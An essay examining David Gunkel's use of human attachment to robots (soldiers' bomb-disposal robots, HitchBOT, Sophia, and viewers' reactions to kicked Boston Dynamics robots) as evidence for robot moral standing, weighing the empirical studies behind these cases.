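# David Gunkel on human attachment to robots as evidence about moral standing

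## What does Gunkel say that attachment to robots shows?

Soldiers who work with bomb-disposal robots sometimes grow attached to them, and some have mourned a robot lost in the field. The robots look like industrial equipment, and the soldiers know that they are tools.

David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology at Northern Illinois University, often cites cases like this when he discusses whether robots can have moral standing. A being has moral standing (many writers say "moral status") when it counts morally in its own right, so that others can owe it something. A child has moral standing, but on the usual view a hammer does not, so anyone who smashes a borrowed hammer wrongs its owner, not the hammer. Robots are manufactured objects like hammers, yet people name them, talk to them and get angry on their behalf. Gunkel's other examples are the public grief over the hitchhiking robot HitchBOT,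 the anger at videos of Boston Dynamics robots being kicked, and Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to the robot Sophia.

Someone might draw several conclusions from these cases, and they are easy to confuse. The most modest is that people respond to robots in this way. A stronger one is that the common view of robots as mere tools doesn't accurately describe how people and robots interact. The strongest is that such responses create obligations towards robots, or reveal obligations that already existed. Someone can accept that soldiers mourn their robots, and even that "tool" is a poor word for what they have lost, and still deny that people have any obligations towards robots.

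### Gunkel's question

Gunkel came to the subject from environmental philosophy. In a 2020 interview on the Machine Ethics podcast, *Robot Rights with David Gunkel*, he said he had been fascinated by how people divide the world into "who" and "what", those who count and things that are only resources. The line has moved over time to include animals and, for some thinkers, the Earth itself, and he wondered whether it might one day include artefacts. He found that the question split technologists and philosophers into two vehement camps. He had no stake in either at the time and wanted to know why the question divided them.

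Gunkel then wrote three books. In *The Machine Question* (2012), he asks first whether a machine could be a moral agent and then whether it could be a moral patient. A moral agent is a being that others can hold responsible for what it does, and a moral patient is a being that others can wrong or benefit. Most adult humans are both. In another interview, the Sentience Institute's *David Gunkel on robot rights* (2022), he illustrated the difference with a dog and a postman. Nobody holds the dog responsible for barking at the postman, but people hold the postman responsible for kicking the dog. The dog is therefore a moral patient but not a moral agent.

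Most of the research Gunkel saw dealt with agency, meaning how to ensure that people build and use intelligent machines in ways that benefit others. That work left open the moral and legal status of the machines themselves as social interaction with them grows. Gunkel refers to this open question in the title of "The Other Question: Can and Should Robots Have Rights?", the article that sets out his position most compactly, published online in 2017.

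In a review of *The Machine Question*, the philosopher Colin Allen disputed Gunkel's claim that a moral agent that is not also a moral patient is unrealistic. Allen argued that a person can be a good surgeon without ever having had an operation, and that engineers have to keep today's machines within ethical limits whatever anyone decides about the machines' own standing. He also found the book inconclusive. Gunkel intended it to be, and ends it by describing the machine question as irresolvable. In his later work, too, he often uses an example to unsettle a position that others take for granted, without offering it as proof of a position of his own.

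*Robot Rights* (2018) sorts the existing literature by two questions, whether robots *can* have rights and whether they *should*, and works through all four combinations of answers. As Leonardo's *Review of Robot Rights* notes, Gunkel does not try to settle the dispute, though in the last chapter he argues for approaching robots through their relations with people. *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023) examines the division of the world into persons and things, which Western law inherited from Rome. Robots are things because they are manufactured, but they talk and interact in ways that people associate with persons. Gunkel concludes that forcing robots into either category will not work and that the division needs rebuilding.

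Gunkel complained on the Machine Ethics podcast that both camps take robot rights to mean human rights. He prefers the analysis of the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who about a century ago divided rights into claims, powers, privileges and immunities. A claim puts a duty on somebody else, a privilege leaves its holder free to do something, a power lets its holder change a legal relation (for instance by waiving a claim), and an immunity protects its holder from having others change one. An entity can have one of these without the rest. In an interview with the Sentience Institute, Gunkel gives the example of twelve US states that gave delivery robots the rights of pedestrians to settle who may use a crosswalk. The legislatures did not decide whether a robot is a person. Robots can clearly have rights in this sense, since a law is enough to grant them. Whether they should is a harder question,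 and a legal right of way does not show that a robot has moral standing.

### The tool view and the properties approach

People who say that robots cannot and should not have rights usually rely on what Gunkel calls the instrumental theory, which holds that every technology is a tool for human ends. On this view, robots are tools and no one can wrong a tool, so the question of robot rights hardly arises. It also holds that if a robot injures someone, whoever made or used it is responsible.

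One of Gunkel's objections to calling robots tools does not depend on feelings. John Danaher, a legal scholar who summarised "The Other Question" on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions in 2017, reports that Gunkel uses a distinction found in Hegel and Marx between tools, which assist a worker, and machines, which can replace one. A robot that learns from its mistakes looks like more than a tool in this sense. The objection is fair as a point about vocabulary, but it does little to show that robots might be moral patients, since an automatic loom also replaces a weaver and nobody thinks a loom can be wronged.

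The main rival to the instrumental theory leaves the door open to robots but sets a test at the entrance. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, lay out this "properties approach" as an inference in three steps:

1. Having a certain property, P, is enough to give a being a certain moral status, S.
2. This particular entity, E, has P.
3. Therefore E has S.

If P is sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, and E is a dog, the result is the standard argument for taking animals seriously. If E is a robot, the conclusion depends on whether the robot is sentient. Most people who take this approach think that robots do not yet have the relevant property but might one day.

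The inference is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise. But if P is only sufficient for moral status, a robot that lacks P might still have moral status on some other ground. To exclude robots, a defender of the approach must add that P is also necessary.

Gunkel has three objections to the approach. First, key words such as "consciousness" and "autonomy" have no settled definitions, and no one can complete step 1 until they do. Second, step 2 faces the problem of other minds, because an observer sees only behaviour and has to infer experience from it. Gunkel's example is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who became convinced that the language model LaMDA was sentient, with only his conversations with it as evidence. The third objection is moral. To find out whether a robot can suffer, someone would have to build a robot that might suffer and then do to it whatever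 causes suffering, which would harm the robot if it can suffer.

Danaher is not much troubled by these difficulties, because they also arise with human beings. Nobody can inspect another person's consciousness either, and people argue about the ethics of bringing new humans into existence. If we can use the properties approach for humans despite these problems, we should be able to use it for robots too. This reply is good as far as it goes, but Gunkel's own view starts from the observation that people treat their neighbours as mattering without first solving the problem of other minds.

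He developed that view, the relational approach, alongside Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna. On this view, moral standing depends on a being's relations to others and how they respond to it, and no inner property has to be established first. One model was environmental ethics. Gunkel says people have responsibilities towards a mountain even though it feels no pain. Much of the rest of the approach comes from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that the encounter with another comes before any knowledge of what the other is.

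### What attachment does in the argument

In "The Other Question," Gunkel uses soldiers' attachment to bomb-disposal robots as evidence against the instrumental theory. The soldiers are better evidence than most of his examples because they rule out two easy explanations. Nobody designed a bomb-disposal robot to be lovable, so critics cannot attribute the attachment to design, as they can when a designer gives a robot big eyes and a soft voice to win affection. The soldiers are also trained operators who know what they are handling, so critics cannot say they are confused about what machines are. Gunkel reasons that if even these soldiers do not experience the robot as a mere tool, the instrumental theory does not fit practice.

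The soldiers' attachment is evidence against the instrumental theory as a description of how people relate to their machines, because the soldiers relate to the robot as something other than a tool. It isn't evidence against the theory as an account of what robots are or how people ought to treat them. A carpenter may treasure a plane that belonged to her father and grieve if a thief takes it, and she will still say, correctly, that it is a tool. The soldiers also believe that the robot is a tool, which if anything supports the theory.

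Gunkel's better argument is practical. He told the Sentience Institute that responding to these devices as if they were just tools "doesn't seem to work", and that robots are as hard to classify as persons as they are to classify as things. He seems to think that a moral and legal framework has to be usable by the people who live under it, and that a framework that ignores how they behave around robots will serve them badly. That is a reason to revise the framework, but not yet a reason to think that people owe robots anything.

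Gunkel raises attachment again in his reply to Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who has long argued that people should build and treat robots only as servants. In her best-known statement of this view, *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) explains that by "slaves" she means "servants you own", and that having servants is good provided it dehumanises no one. Danaher notes that she has since dropped "slaves" for "servants".

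She argues that people are responsible for what robots do, because people design, make and own them and set their goals, directly or indirectly. She fears that if armies or companies begin to speak of machines that make ethical decisions, they will use the machines to avoid blame. She compares this to blaming the privates at the Abu Ghraib prison as "bad apples" when responsibility ran up the chain of command. She also worries that people will waste their limited time and attention for social relationships on machines instead of other people. She allows for exceptions, since isolated elderly people do better with a dog and some might do better with a robot. She also thinks that giving the title of "human" to things that are not human devalues it for those who are.

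Bryson concludes that the duties fall on builders. They should make robots that nobody could have obligations to, with mass-produced bodies, memories continuously backed up elsewhere and, if possible, no human shape. Then nobody would hesitate over whether to save a person or a robot from a burning building. She does not condone mistreating a being with real moral standing, and in an update to the blog post *clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) agrees that nobody should own one. But she argues that people will own whatever they manufacture, so they should not manufacture such beings.

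Gunkel has said that he would not call Bryson wrong, only that her case rests on assumptions about the special place of humans that do not hold up. His main objection in "The Other Question" is that she recommends a kind of asceticism. Under her policy, engineers would have to stop making sociable robots, and everyone else would have to avoid responding to robots socially. The soldiers' attachment to robots without a face, a voice or a human shape suggests that people cannot manage this. Gunkel also worries about how a permanent class of mechanical servants would affect the society that kept it. Danaher likes the charge of asceticism but doubts the worry about servants, which he thinks depends on whether the robots look and act like people.

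But the charge of asceticism overstates what Bryson asks for. She writes in the 2010 chapter that "our task is not to stop people from naming or petting their robots". She observes that some people talk to their plants and others to their doorknobs, and that this does no harm because those around them know that doorknobs do not understand. She wants most people to understand that robots are machines and to spend time and money on them accordingly. A soldier who names a robot and is sad to lose it, but sends it towards the bomb without hesitation, is doing everything Bryson requires. Attachment counts against her proposal only if it changes what people do, for example by making them take risks for a machine or neglect a person for it.

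Bryson also recognizes that people respond to robots in this way. In the mid-1990s she worked on a humanoid robot that did not function at all, and she was astonished by how many well-educated colleagues told her, unprompted, that it would be wrong to unplug it. Bryson treats this response as a mistake to be corrected by better public information, while Gunkel treats such responses as a social fact to which ethics must adapt. Since both accept that the responses occur, more examples of attachment will not settle their disagreement.

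These responses have a larger role in Gunkel's later work. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh argue that the properties approach has the order of events backwards. People already treat a being as someone or as something before they "find" the properties, such as consciousness, that seem to justify doing so. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh do not apply this argument to the soldiers, but it would mean that talk of a robot's personality or courage comes after the bond and does not explain it.

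This is plausible as psychology, and even a critic can accept it. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who agrees that people do not typically start with a neutral list of properties and reason their way to moral consideration. But Nyholm denies that this makes the properties unimportant to what treatment is *appropriate*. Similarly, a doctor may suspect an illness at a glance but still needs tests to find out whether the suspicion is right. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that nobody has access to what a being is in itself, only to how it appears in relation to others, so there is no independent test. This claim is much broader than anything the soldiers' attachment to robots could establish. It rests on a general theory of knowledge, which the robots only illustrate.

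### What Gunkel does not claim

Gunkel thinks anthropomorphism, or attributing human traits to nonhuman things, is a normal part of social life. Children thank Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and audiences weep for characters in films. He thinks people should learn to manage the habit because prohibiting it will not work. When the Sentience Institute asked him whether it is good or bad that people respond to devices as if they were sentient, he declined to say either. He does not argue that robots have rights because people love them, and he criticises the robot ethicist Kate Darling for an argument that he thinks comes too close to this. One of his objections is that feelings about robots differ from person to person and it is unclear whose should count.

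In the same interview he said that "our current technologies don't have interests". Unlike a dog, which wants food and a walk, a present-day robot wants nothing. He accepts that this may change, but he does not want to delay the discussion until it does. For now, he said, the interests at stake are human ones, and the task is to fit robots into moral and legal life in a way that makes sense for people.

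If a moral patient is a being that others can wrong or benefit, this concession makes it hard to see how a present-day robot could be one, since it is unclear what would count as wronging something that has no interests. Gunkel can point to mountains and rivers, which people protect without supposing that they want anything, and to the delivery robots with their right of way. But Bryson could accept that right of way too, because she holds that people have obligations regarding robots, though not to them, and a traffic rule that keeps the pavements orderly is an obligation of that kind. The relational approach also allows for responsibilities towards the robot itself, and Gunkel needs more than the observation that soldiers grieve to support such responsibilities.

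## What happened with the soldiers' robots, HitchBOT and Sophia?

### The soldiers

Gunkel writes that soldiers name their bomb-disposal robots, promote them, risk their own lives to protect them and mourn their loss. He cites three authors together for all four claims, though the claims are not equally well supported. Julie Carpenter interviewed soldiers who work with the robots, P. W. Singer wrote *Wired for War* (2009), a book on battlefield robotics, and Joel Garreau reported on soldiers and their robots for the *Washington Post* in 2007.

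Of the three accounts, only Carpenter's is a systematic study. For *The Quiet Professional*, her doctoral research at the University of Washington, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal specialists, 22 men and one woman. She recruited them through social networks and military contacts and offered each $35. Each session lasted about an hour and consisted of a questionnaire followed by twelve open questions. She interviewed nine people in person and fourteen over Skype. She and a colleague coded the transcripts separately and compared their readings, and two serving specialists checked the findings. She could not watch the teams at work, so the study records only what operators said about their robots. She also warns that such a small sample may not represent bomb-disposal personnel in general.

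All 23 defined a robot as a tool, a machine or a mechanical system. "The reason why we're using robots is because they're expendable," said Rashad, an Army sergeant. Several dismissed the idea of emotional attachment to one. Aaron, also in the Army, said that if his team felt anything towards their robot, it was mostly anger and frustration, because it kept losing its radio link and sometimes spun in circles for no apparent reason.

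Yet many of the same people talked about their robots in ways people don't talk about tools. Brady's team called theirs Elly. He coaxed her along at the controls, called her "honey" and hosed her down after a job. Ben, in the Air Force, spoke of "a sense of loss" when something happened to a robot, though he said it came nowhere near the loss of a friend. After a bomb destroyed his friend's robot, someone put up a sign on the base asking the friend by name why he had killed it.

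Jed, a Navy team leader, went back and forth the most. "It's not a hammer, it's not a wrench, it's not completely inanimate," he said of the robot. But when he described losing one, he called it "just a machine, a tool." He said he was happy the bomb had hit the robot and not the team, then added, "Poor little fella."

Carpenter calls this the Robot Accommodation Dilemma. Operators have conflicting feelings about a machine that does partly human work, and they have not settled on a consistent way to treat it. Her findings partly support Gunkel. The operators used this kind of language for robots but not for their other everyday equipment, so the robots seem to occupy an unusual place among their tools. But Carpenter points out that people also name cars, tanks and rifles.

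Some of her other findings fit Gunkel's use of the case less well. He tends to present attachment as something people cannot prevent. In *The Other Question*, his slides for a talk, Gunkel (2019) contrasts the head, which knows the thing is just a robot, with the heart, which "cannot help but like it".

Carpenter's operators apparently had a choice, at least sometimes, about how they responded to their robots. She reports that they gave robots human or animal traits knowingly and playfully, and generally with limited emotional investment. Connor's team slept in its truck for much of the week, with the robot in the centre aisle, and its most junior member named the robot Danielle so that he would have a woman to cuddle at night. After a bomb destroyed Danielle, the team voted on names for later robots. Jed remembered that a younger team had named its robots while an older one never got round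 to it. This weakens Gunkel's charge that Bryson demands an impossible asceticism, since people who choose to name a robot could choose not to. But it doesn't refute the charge, because Jed also said that affection grows with time and with the number of dangerous jobs the robot has done.

Many operators also described the robot as part of themselves. David, an Army sergeant, called it "an extension of my hands". Simon, a Marine, said you could tell an operator's attitudes from the way the robot worked, and Jed's ideal robot was a remote-controlled copy of himself. This is awkward for the relational approach, which is about how people respond to something other than themselves. An operator who loses a robot that felt like part of his body has lost something important, but not obviously a companion.

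### Did attachment change what the soldiers did?

The operators told Carpenter that attachment to a robot did not lead them to put themselves in danger for it. They said the risk of losing a robot had no effect on whether they sent it in. Attachment that led soldiers to endanger themselves would be a much more serious matter than a name painted on a robot's side.

Asked whether danger to the robot had ever affected his decisions, Brady said "yes and no". He would always rather lose a robot than a person, and he didn't think he would miss a particular one, because the team had spares. But each robot had its quirks, and after four months with one he did not want to learn another's. This is a kind of attachment to an individual machine, but a driver might feel the same about an old van.

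The operators Carpenter interviewed denied that attachment to their robots affected their decisions, but she was less sure. In the university's own report on the study, *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, Armstrong quotes her as saying that emotional attachment to something "will affect your decision-making". Her concern was mainly about future robots that look more like people or animals. Many headlines reported this concern, and readers could easily mistake it for a finding of the study.

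People may be wrong about their own behaviour, and a bomb-disposal specialist has professional reasons not to admit hesitating over a machine. Some experimental evidence also points the other way. In Contact Air Land and Sea's *Study finds soldiers care about robots*, a Professor Billinghurst describes an experiment in which people working with a robot that had been given a personality took on extra work and more personal risk to avoid sacrificing it. The risks in an experiment are unlike those of a live bomb, so this result doesn't refute what the operators said, but it is a reason not to treat it as conclusive.

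### Promotions, rescues and tears

The claim about promotions goes back to Garreau's reporting. The troops of the 737th Ordnance Company had a robot they called Sgt. Talon, which had survived several explosions at close range. According to Reason's *Do Androids Dream They Hear Electric Men and Monkeys in the Jungle*, they promoted it to staff sergeant and gave it three "purple hearts", after the medal for soldiers wounded or killed in action. Strange Horizons traces the same story to the Washington Post in 2007. The honours came from the robot's own unit, and nothing in either account suggests that the Army recognised them. Gunkel writes of Packbots, but this robot was a Talon, a different model from a different manufacturer, though the error doesn't affect his argument.

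Garreau also tells of a technician who brought the remains of his robot, Scooby-Doo, to a repair shop near Baghdad in a small box. The man was "visibly upset", refused a new robot and wanted Scooby-Doo back. Hills quotes the passage in *Robots Are a Soldier's Best Friend*. Brady's remark about quirks gives a practical reason to refuse a replacement, but it hardly explains the technician's distress. Garreau's article also describes an Army colonel who stops a test in which a many-legged robot clears mines by stepping on them, because he finds the test "inhumane". His reaction is unusual among these cases because it changed what happened to the robot.

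Gunkel writes of soldiers who risk their lives for robots, but the claim appears to rest on one second-hand report about one soldier. According to the Oklahoma Gazette's summary of an interview with Singer, the soldier crossed 160 feet of machine-gun fire to retrieve his robot. The newspaper attributes this to the soldier's attachment. But in Carpenter's study, the best on the subject, interviewees describe walking out to fetch robots that had got stuck or lost their signal simply because the team needed them back. The soldier under fire might have had the same reason, or both reasons.

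Singer's version of the Scooby-Doo story, as the Gazette gives it, also has the soldier bringing in his robot "with tears in his eyes", whereas Garreau's technician was only visibly upset. Singer may have had further information, but stories about soldiers and robots tend to become more moving as people retell them, and the best-known one is a good example.

### The funeral of Boomer

In the familiar version of the story, American soldiers in Iraq buried a small robot called Boomer with full military honours. In *Requiem for a War Robot*, González (2022) describes soldiers and Marines gathered round an open grave at Camp Taji, north of Baghdad, in 114-degree heat. A bugle plays "Taps", a soldier fires a 21-gun salute, and Boomer receives a Bronze Star and a Purple Heart.

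The earliest traceable source gives much less detail. On 18 September 2013, PBS NewsHour's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* reported on Carpenter's study, and soldiers began to trade stories about it on Reddit. The next day, Schroeder's *Soldiers on Reddit talk about relationships with their robots* quoted an anonymous user who wrote that "some of the grunts I worked with" had lost a MARCbot, a small camera-carrying robot, and had given it the two medals and a burial with a 21-gun salute at Taji. The comment, as Schroeder quotes it, doesn't name the robot, give a date, or mention a bugle or the heat, and the writer doesn't say that he was there.

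Within days the story had grown. On 23 September (the date given in Carpenter's *Press coverage*), The Christian Science Monitor's *For a fallen robot, a 21-gun salute* reported that soldiers had honoured robots with 21-gun salutes, in the plural. González later dated the medals to 2013. American forces had completed their withdrawal from Iraq in December 2011, so 2013 is more likely the year of the Reddit comment than of the medals. He also quotes a Marine who "told" him about an obnoxious robot that kept driving into ditches, in words almost identical to another Reddit comment that Schroeder had published in 2013. González may have interviewed the man who wrote it, but his account is still poor independent evidence for the funeral.

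Boomer's funeral may still have happened, although the details are not reliable. Soldiers have probably held funerals for robots, since Singer had mentioned a military funeral for one years earlier, and Carpenter told her university that some of her interviewees "had a funeral" for one. It is unclear how seriously the mourners took such ceremonies. The sign on Ben's base was a joke about a real loss, and a burial with medals could be the same kind of joke on a larger scale. But the Reddit user defended the ceremony in earnest, saying that the robots "save so many lives", and mentioned that it had upset some people, presumably because they thought these honours belonged to human beings.

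Gunkel doesn't need the story of Boomer to make the modest claim that soldiers respond to robots as something other than ordinary equipment. Carpenter's interviews provide good evidence of naming and some sense of loss, which is enough to support this claim. The dramatic claims about sacrifice and solemn mourning would suggest that soldiers treat robots as comrades, but they have the weakest evidence.

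### HitchBOT

HitchBOT was a Canadian experiment by David Harris Smith of McMaster University and Frauke Zeller, then at Ryerson University. They wanted to find out whether a robot could trust people, rather than the more usual question of whether people can trust robots. They built it cheaply, with a plastic bucket for a body, foam pool noodles for arms and legs, rubber boots and a simple face made of lights. It could hold a basic conversation and report its location, but it couldn't walk, so it needed strangers to pick it up to get anywhere. Social media posts described its travels in the first person.

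In the summer of 2014, strangers drove HitchBOT across Canada, from Halifax to Victoria. It then travelled in Germany and the Netherlands. In mid-July 2015 it set out from Massachusetts for San Francisco, but somebody in Philadelphia tore it apart at the start of August.

Gunkel is interested in how the public responded to the vandalism. Many people expressed grief or anger online, some Philadelphians apologised to the robot directly, and others offered to help rebuild it. But plenty of people were indifferent, mocked the mourners for grieving over a bucket, or joked that a visitor to Philadelphia should expect this. An account that mentions only the apologies makes the public seem far more united than it was.

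HitchBOT is also weaker evidence than the soldiers' robots. Its makers, unlike the Talon's, designed it to be likeable and gave it a voice. Most of the mourners had never met it and knew it only as a character in a story. Some were probably embarrassed for their city or sorry for the researchers, and apologizing to the robot may have been a natural way to say so.

The wording of such messages doesn't help much in telling these feelings apart. For the study *Death of a Robot*, researchers collected Twitter reactions to the end of several robots, including the Mars rover Opportunity and the home robot Jibo, and to the deaths of people and animals and the loss of other objects. They removed identifying details and asked participants what each message was about. Participants thought most of the messages were about humans. Perhaps people grieve for robots much as they grieve for each other. Or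 perhaps people on social media express sorrow in a standard way, whatever they have lost and however much they mind.

The drivers who carried HitchBOT across Canada provide better evidence than the tweets, because they spent time and effort on it. But they too knew they were taking part in a popular project, and giving HitchBOT a lift was partly a favour to the people following its journey.

### Sophia

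Sophia is a robot with a woman's face that Hanson Robotics, a Hong Kong company, built to talk with people and appear on stage. On 25 October 2017, the date given in Cato Unbound's *Citizen Robot* (2018), Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference in Riyadh that it had made Sophia a citizen.

The Saudi government did not publicly explain which rights and duties came with Sophia's citizenship, or who would exercise them on the robot's behalf. A citizen can usually hold a passport, own property and go to court, but there is no sign that Sophia could do any of these things in practice. The company could still exhibit, alter and switch off the robot.

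When Saudi Arabia gave Sophia the title of citizen in front of investors, critics were quick to compare the robot's treatment with that of people living there. Sophia had appeared on stage without a headscarf or a male guardian, at a time when Saudi women needed a guardian's permission to travel abroad. Migrant workers could spend decades in the country with little hope of citizenship, and many could not change jobs or leave without their employer's consent.

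*Sophia the Robot as a Political Choreography to Advance Economic Interests* (Parviainen and Coeckelbergh, 2024) treats the robot's appearances as a political performance. Coeckelbergh shares Gunkel's view that moral standing depends on relations, so someone who holds that view can still regard people's relation to Sophia as publicity.

Sophia therefore doesn't belong with the other two cases. The soldiers and HitchBOT's admirers had feelings about a robot, or at least behaved as if they did. Saudi Arabia made an announcement, which requires no attachment. If the announcement is evidence of anything, it is evidence about whether robots *can* have rights, not whether they *should*. In the 2019 slides Gunkel quotes David Hume's warning against sliding from what is the case to what ought to be. A state could grant a robot rights without showing that the robot should have them.

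Sophia is a poor example even on the first question, because Sophia's citizenship has no content comparable to the delivery robots' right of way, which at least defines what they may do and where. Gunkel seems to make little of the citizenship. The text of the 2019 slides never mentions Sophia, although some slides are only pictures.

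## How do people react when a robot is kicked?

### Spot, Atlas and the hockey stick

In February 2015 Boston Dynamics, a robotics company that Google then owned, released a video of Spot, a four-legged robot weighing 160 pounds. Employees kick it in the side as it walks. It staggers but stays on its feet, which is what the company wanted to show. A year later the company released a video of Atlas, a humanoid robot. A handler pushes Atlas off balance with a hockey stick, and then an employee shoves it down from behind, according to CBS News' *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot won't be pushed around*.

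Some viewers found this hard to watch. CNNMoney's *Google wants you to kick this robot puppy* (2015) quotes a Reddit user who knew that Spot wasn't sentient but expected to feel "a twinge of guilt" after kicking it. The Independent's *Robot dog* says that Spot seemed to cower and that its motors sounded a little like whimpering, but admits that the cowering was probably partly projection.

In *I saw it on YouTube!*, Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020) say the outcry was so widespread that the animal-rights group PETA had to get involved. PETA's statement was milder than this suggests. PETA said that it dealt with real animal abuse every day and "won't lose sleep over this incident", though most reasonable people would find "even the idea of such violence inappropriate". Bryson could agree with this statement, since PETA objected to violence without calling Spot a victim.

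The tweets that journalists and philosophers quote are hand-picked, so they are weak evidence of what most viewers felt. Darrow (2016), in *Robot Lovers Say 'Stop the Abuse!'*, printed a few that pitied Atlas and others that joked about robot overlords. Much of the protest was a joke too. Digital Trends' *The latest Boston Dynamics video has inspired tons of 'Robot Lives Matter'* describes a mock charity advert for the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Androids, which had 680,000 views. Researchers writing in The Conversation's *Is Spot a good dog?* examined 88,970 tweets about Spot and found a good deal of dark humour, sarcasm and suspicion about the robot's purpose. But those tweets cover everything Spot did between 2007 and 2020, so they don't measure the reaction to the kick specifically.

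A much larger sample of comments offers stronger evidence of sympathy. Tolj, Neef and Bruno (2026), in *Sympathy as a Lens for Human–Robot Interaction*, collected 103,413 YouTube comments on videos of people mistreating robots, including Spot, Atlas and cart-shaped delivery robots. They had six language programs sort the comments into positive, neutral and negative. All six agreed on 27,427 comments, most of them negative, and the robot's shape made almost no difference. The negative comments often included phrases such as "stop bullying" and "poor Austin" (Austin is a delivery robot).

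Some people therefore do pity robots, as journalists reported, but it is unclear how common this is. The programs had trouble with sarcasm and film references, so the quarter of the comments they agreed on is probably more earnest than the rest. Few viewers comment at all. By May 2025, the Atlas video had almost 41 million views and about 47,000 comments, or one for every 865 views.

### The experiment Gunkel co-wrote

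To get better evidence than this, Küster and colleagues recruited 160 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and showed each of them one video from YouTube. Two of the videos showed Spot or Atlas displaying its abilities, such as Spot opening a door. Two more showed a person harming the same robots during a task, for example by hitting them with a hockey stick. The fifth showed a Roomba, a small vacuum-cleaning robot, which nobody harmed.

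Participants then rated the robot on scales from 1 to 7. Seven questions covered its capacity for experience, such as whether it could feel fear or pleasure, and seven covered agency, such as whether it could plan and remember. Two were about consciousness and one was about pain. The researchers measured what they called moral patiency by asking whether people should treat the robot with compassion and fairness and whether it deserved protection from harm. Participants who had watched someone harm a robot also rated that person's behaviour from 1 (definitely wrong) to 7 (definitely right).

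The researchers expected participants to attribute more of a mind to the robots that were harmed. In earlier experiments, people had attributed more mind even to a corpse or a patient in a vegetative state when someone deliberately abused it. One explanation is that people who see a wrongdoer look for a victim who can suffer. But harm had no significant overall effect on the minds that participants attributed to the robots. They rated Spot as less conscious when someone was harming it. Unharmed Spot received the highest consciousness rating of all, perhaps because people don't expect a mechanical dog to open a door.

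Participants thought Atlas deserved more compassion and protection when it was harmed than when it was unharmed, and more than Spot did when Spot was harmed. Harm made no significant difference to how much compassion and protection they thought Spot deserved.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Spot | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity for experience | 2.06 | 1.57 |
| Agency | 3.76 | 3.09 |
| Consciousness | 3.45 | 2.72 |
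| Capacity for pain | 1.75 | 1.50 |
| Rightness of the harm (harmed robots only) | 3.91 | 3.13 |

These results suggest little outrage. Hardly anyone thought either robot could feel pain. The average rating for harming Spot was 3.91, almost exactly the middle of the scale, and harming Atlas was rated only mildly wrong. Some participants may have felt strongly, but a typical person asked for an opinion seems much calmer than the people who volunteer one on Twitter.

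Küster and colleagues report that participants thought Spot was more conscious but Atlas more deserving of protection, so people may grant a robot some moral status without first deciding that it is conscious. The researchers write that this "lends experimental credibility" to the relational approach of Gunkel and Coeckelbergh. They also call the result preliminary, describe the gap between consciousness and protection as only a possible one, and ask for tests with other entities and in other settings.

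Spot's higher consciousness ratings came from the videos in which nobody harmed the robots. When participants watched someone harm Spot or Atlas, their consciousness ratings did not differ significantly, but Atlas seemed to deserve more protection. So participants favoured Atlas over a robot they thought about equally conscious, rather than more conscious, and they thought neither was very conscious. If the difference in protection is real, something other than consciousness produced it, and to that extent the result supports Gunkel.

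It is harder to say what that something was. Atlas's humanlike shape is a fact about Atlas, not about anyone's relationship with it. The participants' only relationship with either robot in the study was a minute or two of video. Gunkel could reply that how a being appears to others is already part of its relation to them. But if appearance counts as a relation, it is hard to think of a result that would have counted against the relational approach.

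The videos also differed in length and in how people treated the robot. The clip of someone harming Spot was *Testing Robustness*, a video of about a minute that Boston Dynamics released in 2018, not the famous kick of 2015. The corresponding Atlas clip lasts two minutes and 41 seconds and includes scenes in which nobody touches the robot. Its viewers had more than twice as long to warm to Atlas.

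The groups were also small. Judging from the published statistics, about 129 people watched the four videos of Spot and Atlas, or about 32 per video, although the researchers assumed 40 per video when they calculated how large an effect they could detect. Only about 65 people judged the harm itself. The difference between 3.13 and 3.91 narrowly met the usual threshold for statistical significance, but no longer did once the researchers accounted for participants' gender.

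The most frustrating limitation is that no participants saw anyone kick the Roomba. The researchers used it only to compare how familiar people were with the robots, how uncomfortable robots made them, and what they hoped and feared from AI. Spot and Atlas produced more discomfort than the Roomba, but also more optimism about AI. If some participants had watched a person kick a vacuum cleaner, the experiment could have shown whether Spot and Atlas get more protection than a household appliance. The dispute over the instrumental theory depends on that comparison. Even then, the ratings would measure what people judge, not what they owe a robot.

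### Pity and obedience

The experiment belongs to a line of research that began with ordinary computers. In the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass found that people follow social rules with simple machines. For example, they are polite to a computer, and they tell it personal things if it first displays information about itself. Nass and his colleague Youngme Moon attributed this to mindless habit, with people repeating routines they learned with each other. If they are right, the behaviour is poor evidence about moral standing, since someone can be polite to a machine without considering whether it is owed politeness.

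Later researchers studied emotional responses as well as politeness. Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues (2013) showed people videos of someone either petting or torturing Pleo, a toy robot dinosaur. The torture raised viewers' physiological arousal, and they said they felt concern for the robot. Suzuki and colleagues (2015) recorded brain activity while people looked at pictures of painful events, such as a knife cutting into a human or a robot finger, and found similar signs of empathy for both. However, Tolj and colleagues describe a follow-up to the Pleo study in which Rosenthal-von der Pütten's group found clearly stronger responses to the abuse of a human than to the abuse of a robot.

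Christoph Bartneck's experiments point the other way. He adapted Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person electric shocks. Participants were less reluctant to harm a robot than a human being. They often looked uncomfortable, especially if the robot seemed intelligent, but they complied. People can evidently feel sorry for a robot and still hurt it, much as Carpenter's operators could name a robot and still send it towards a bomb.

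A later study by Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), *The morality of abusing a robot*, looks more favourable to robots, as it found no significant difference between how people judged abuse of a human and abuse of a robot. The special-effects studio Corridor Digital had made a spoof in which people torment a computer-generated Atlas. A human actor had performed the robot's movements, so the studio had footage of the same abuse with a human victim and with a robot one. Bartneck and Keijsers showed 14 of these clips to 127 people, each of whom saw only one kind of victim. On a seven-point scale from "forbidden" to "required", abuse of the human averaged 2.40 and abuse of the robot 2.53.

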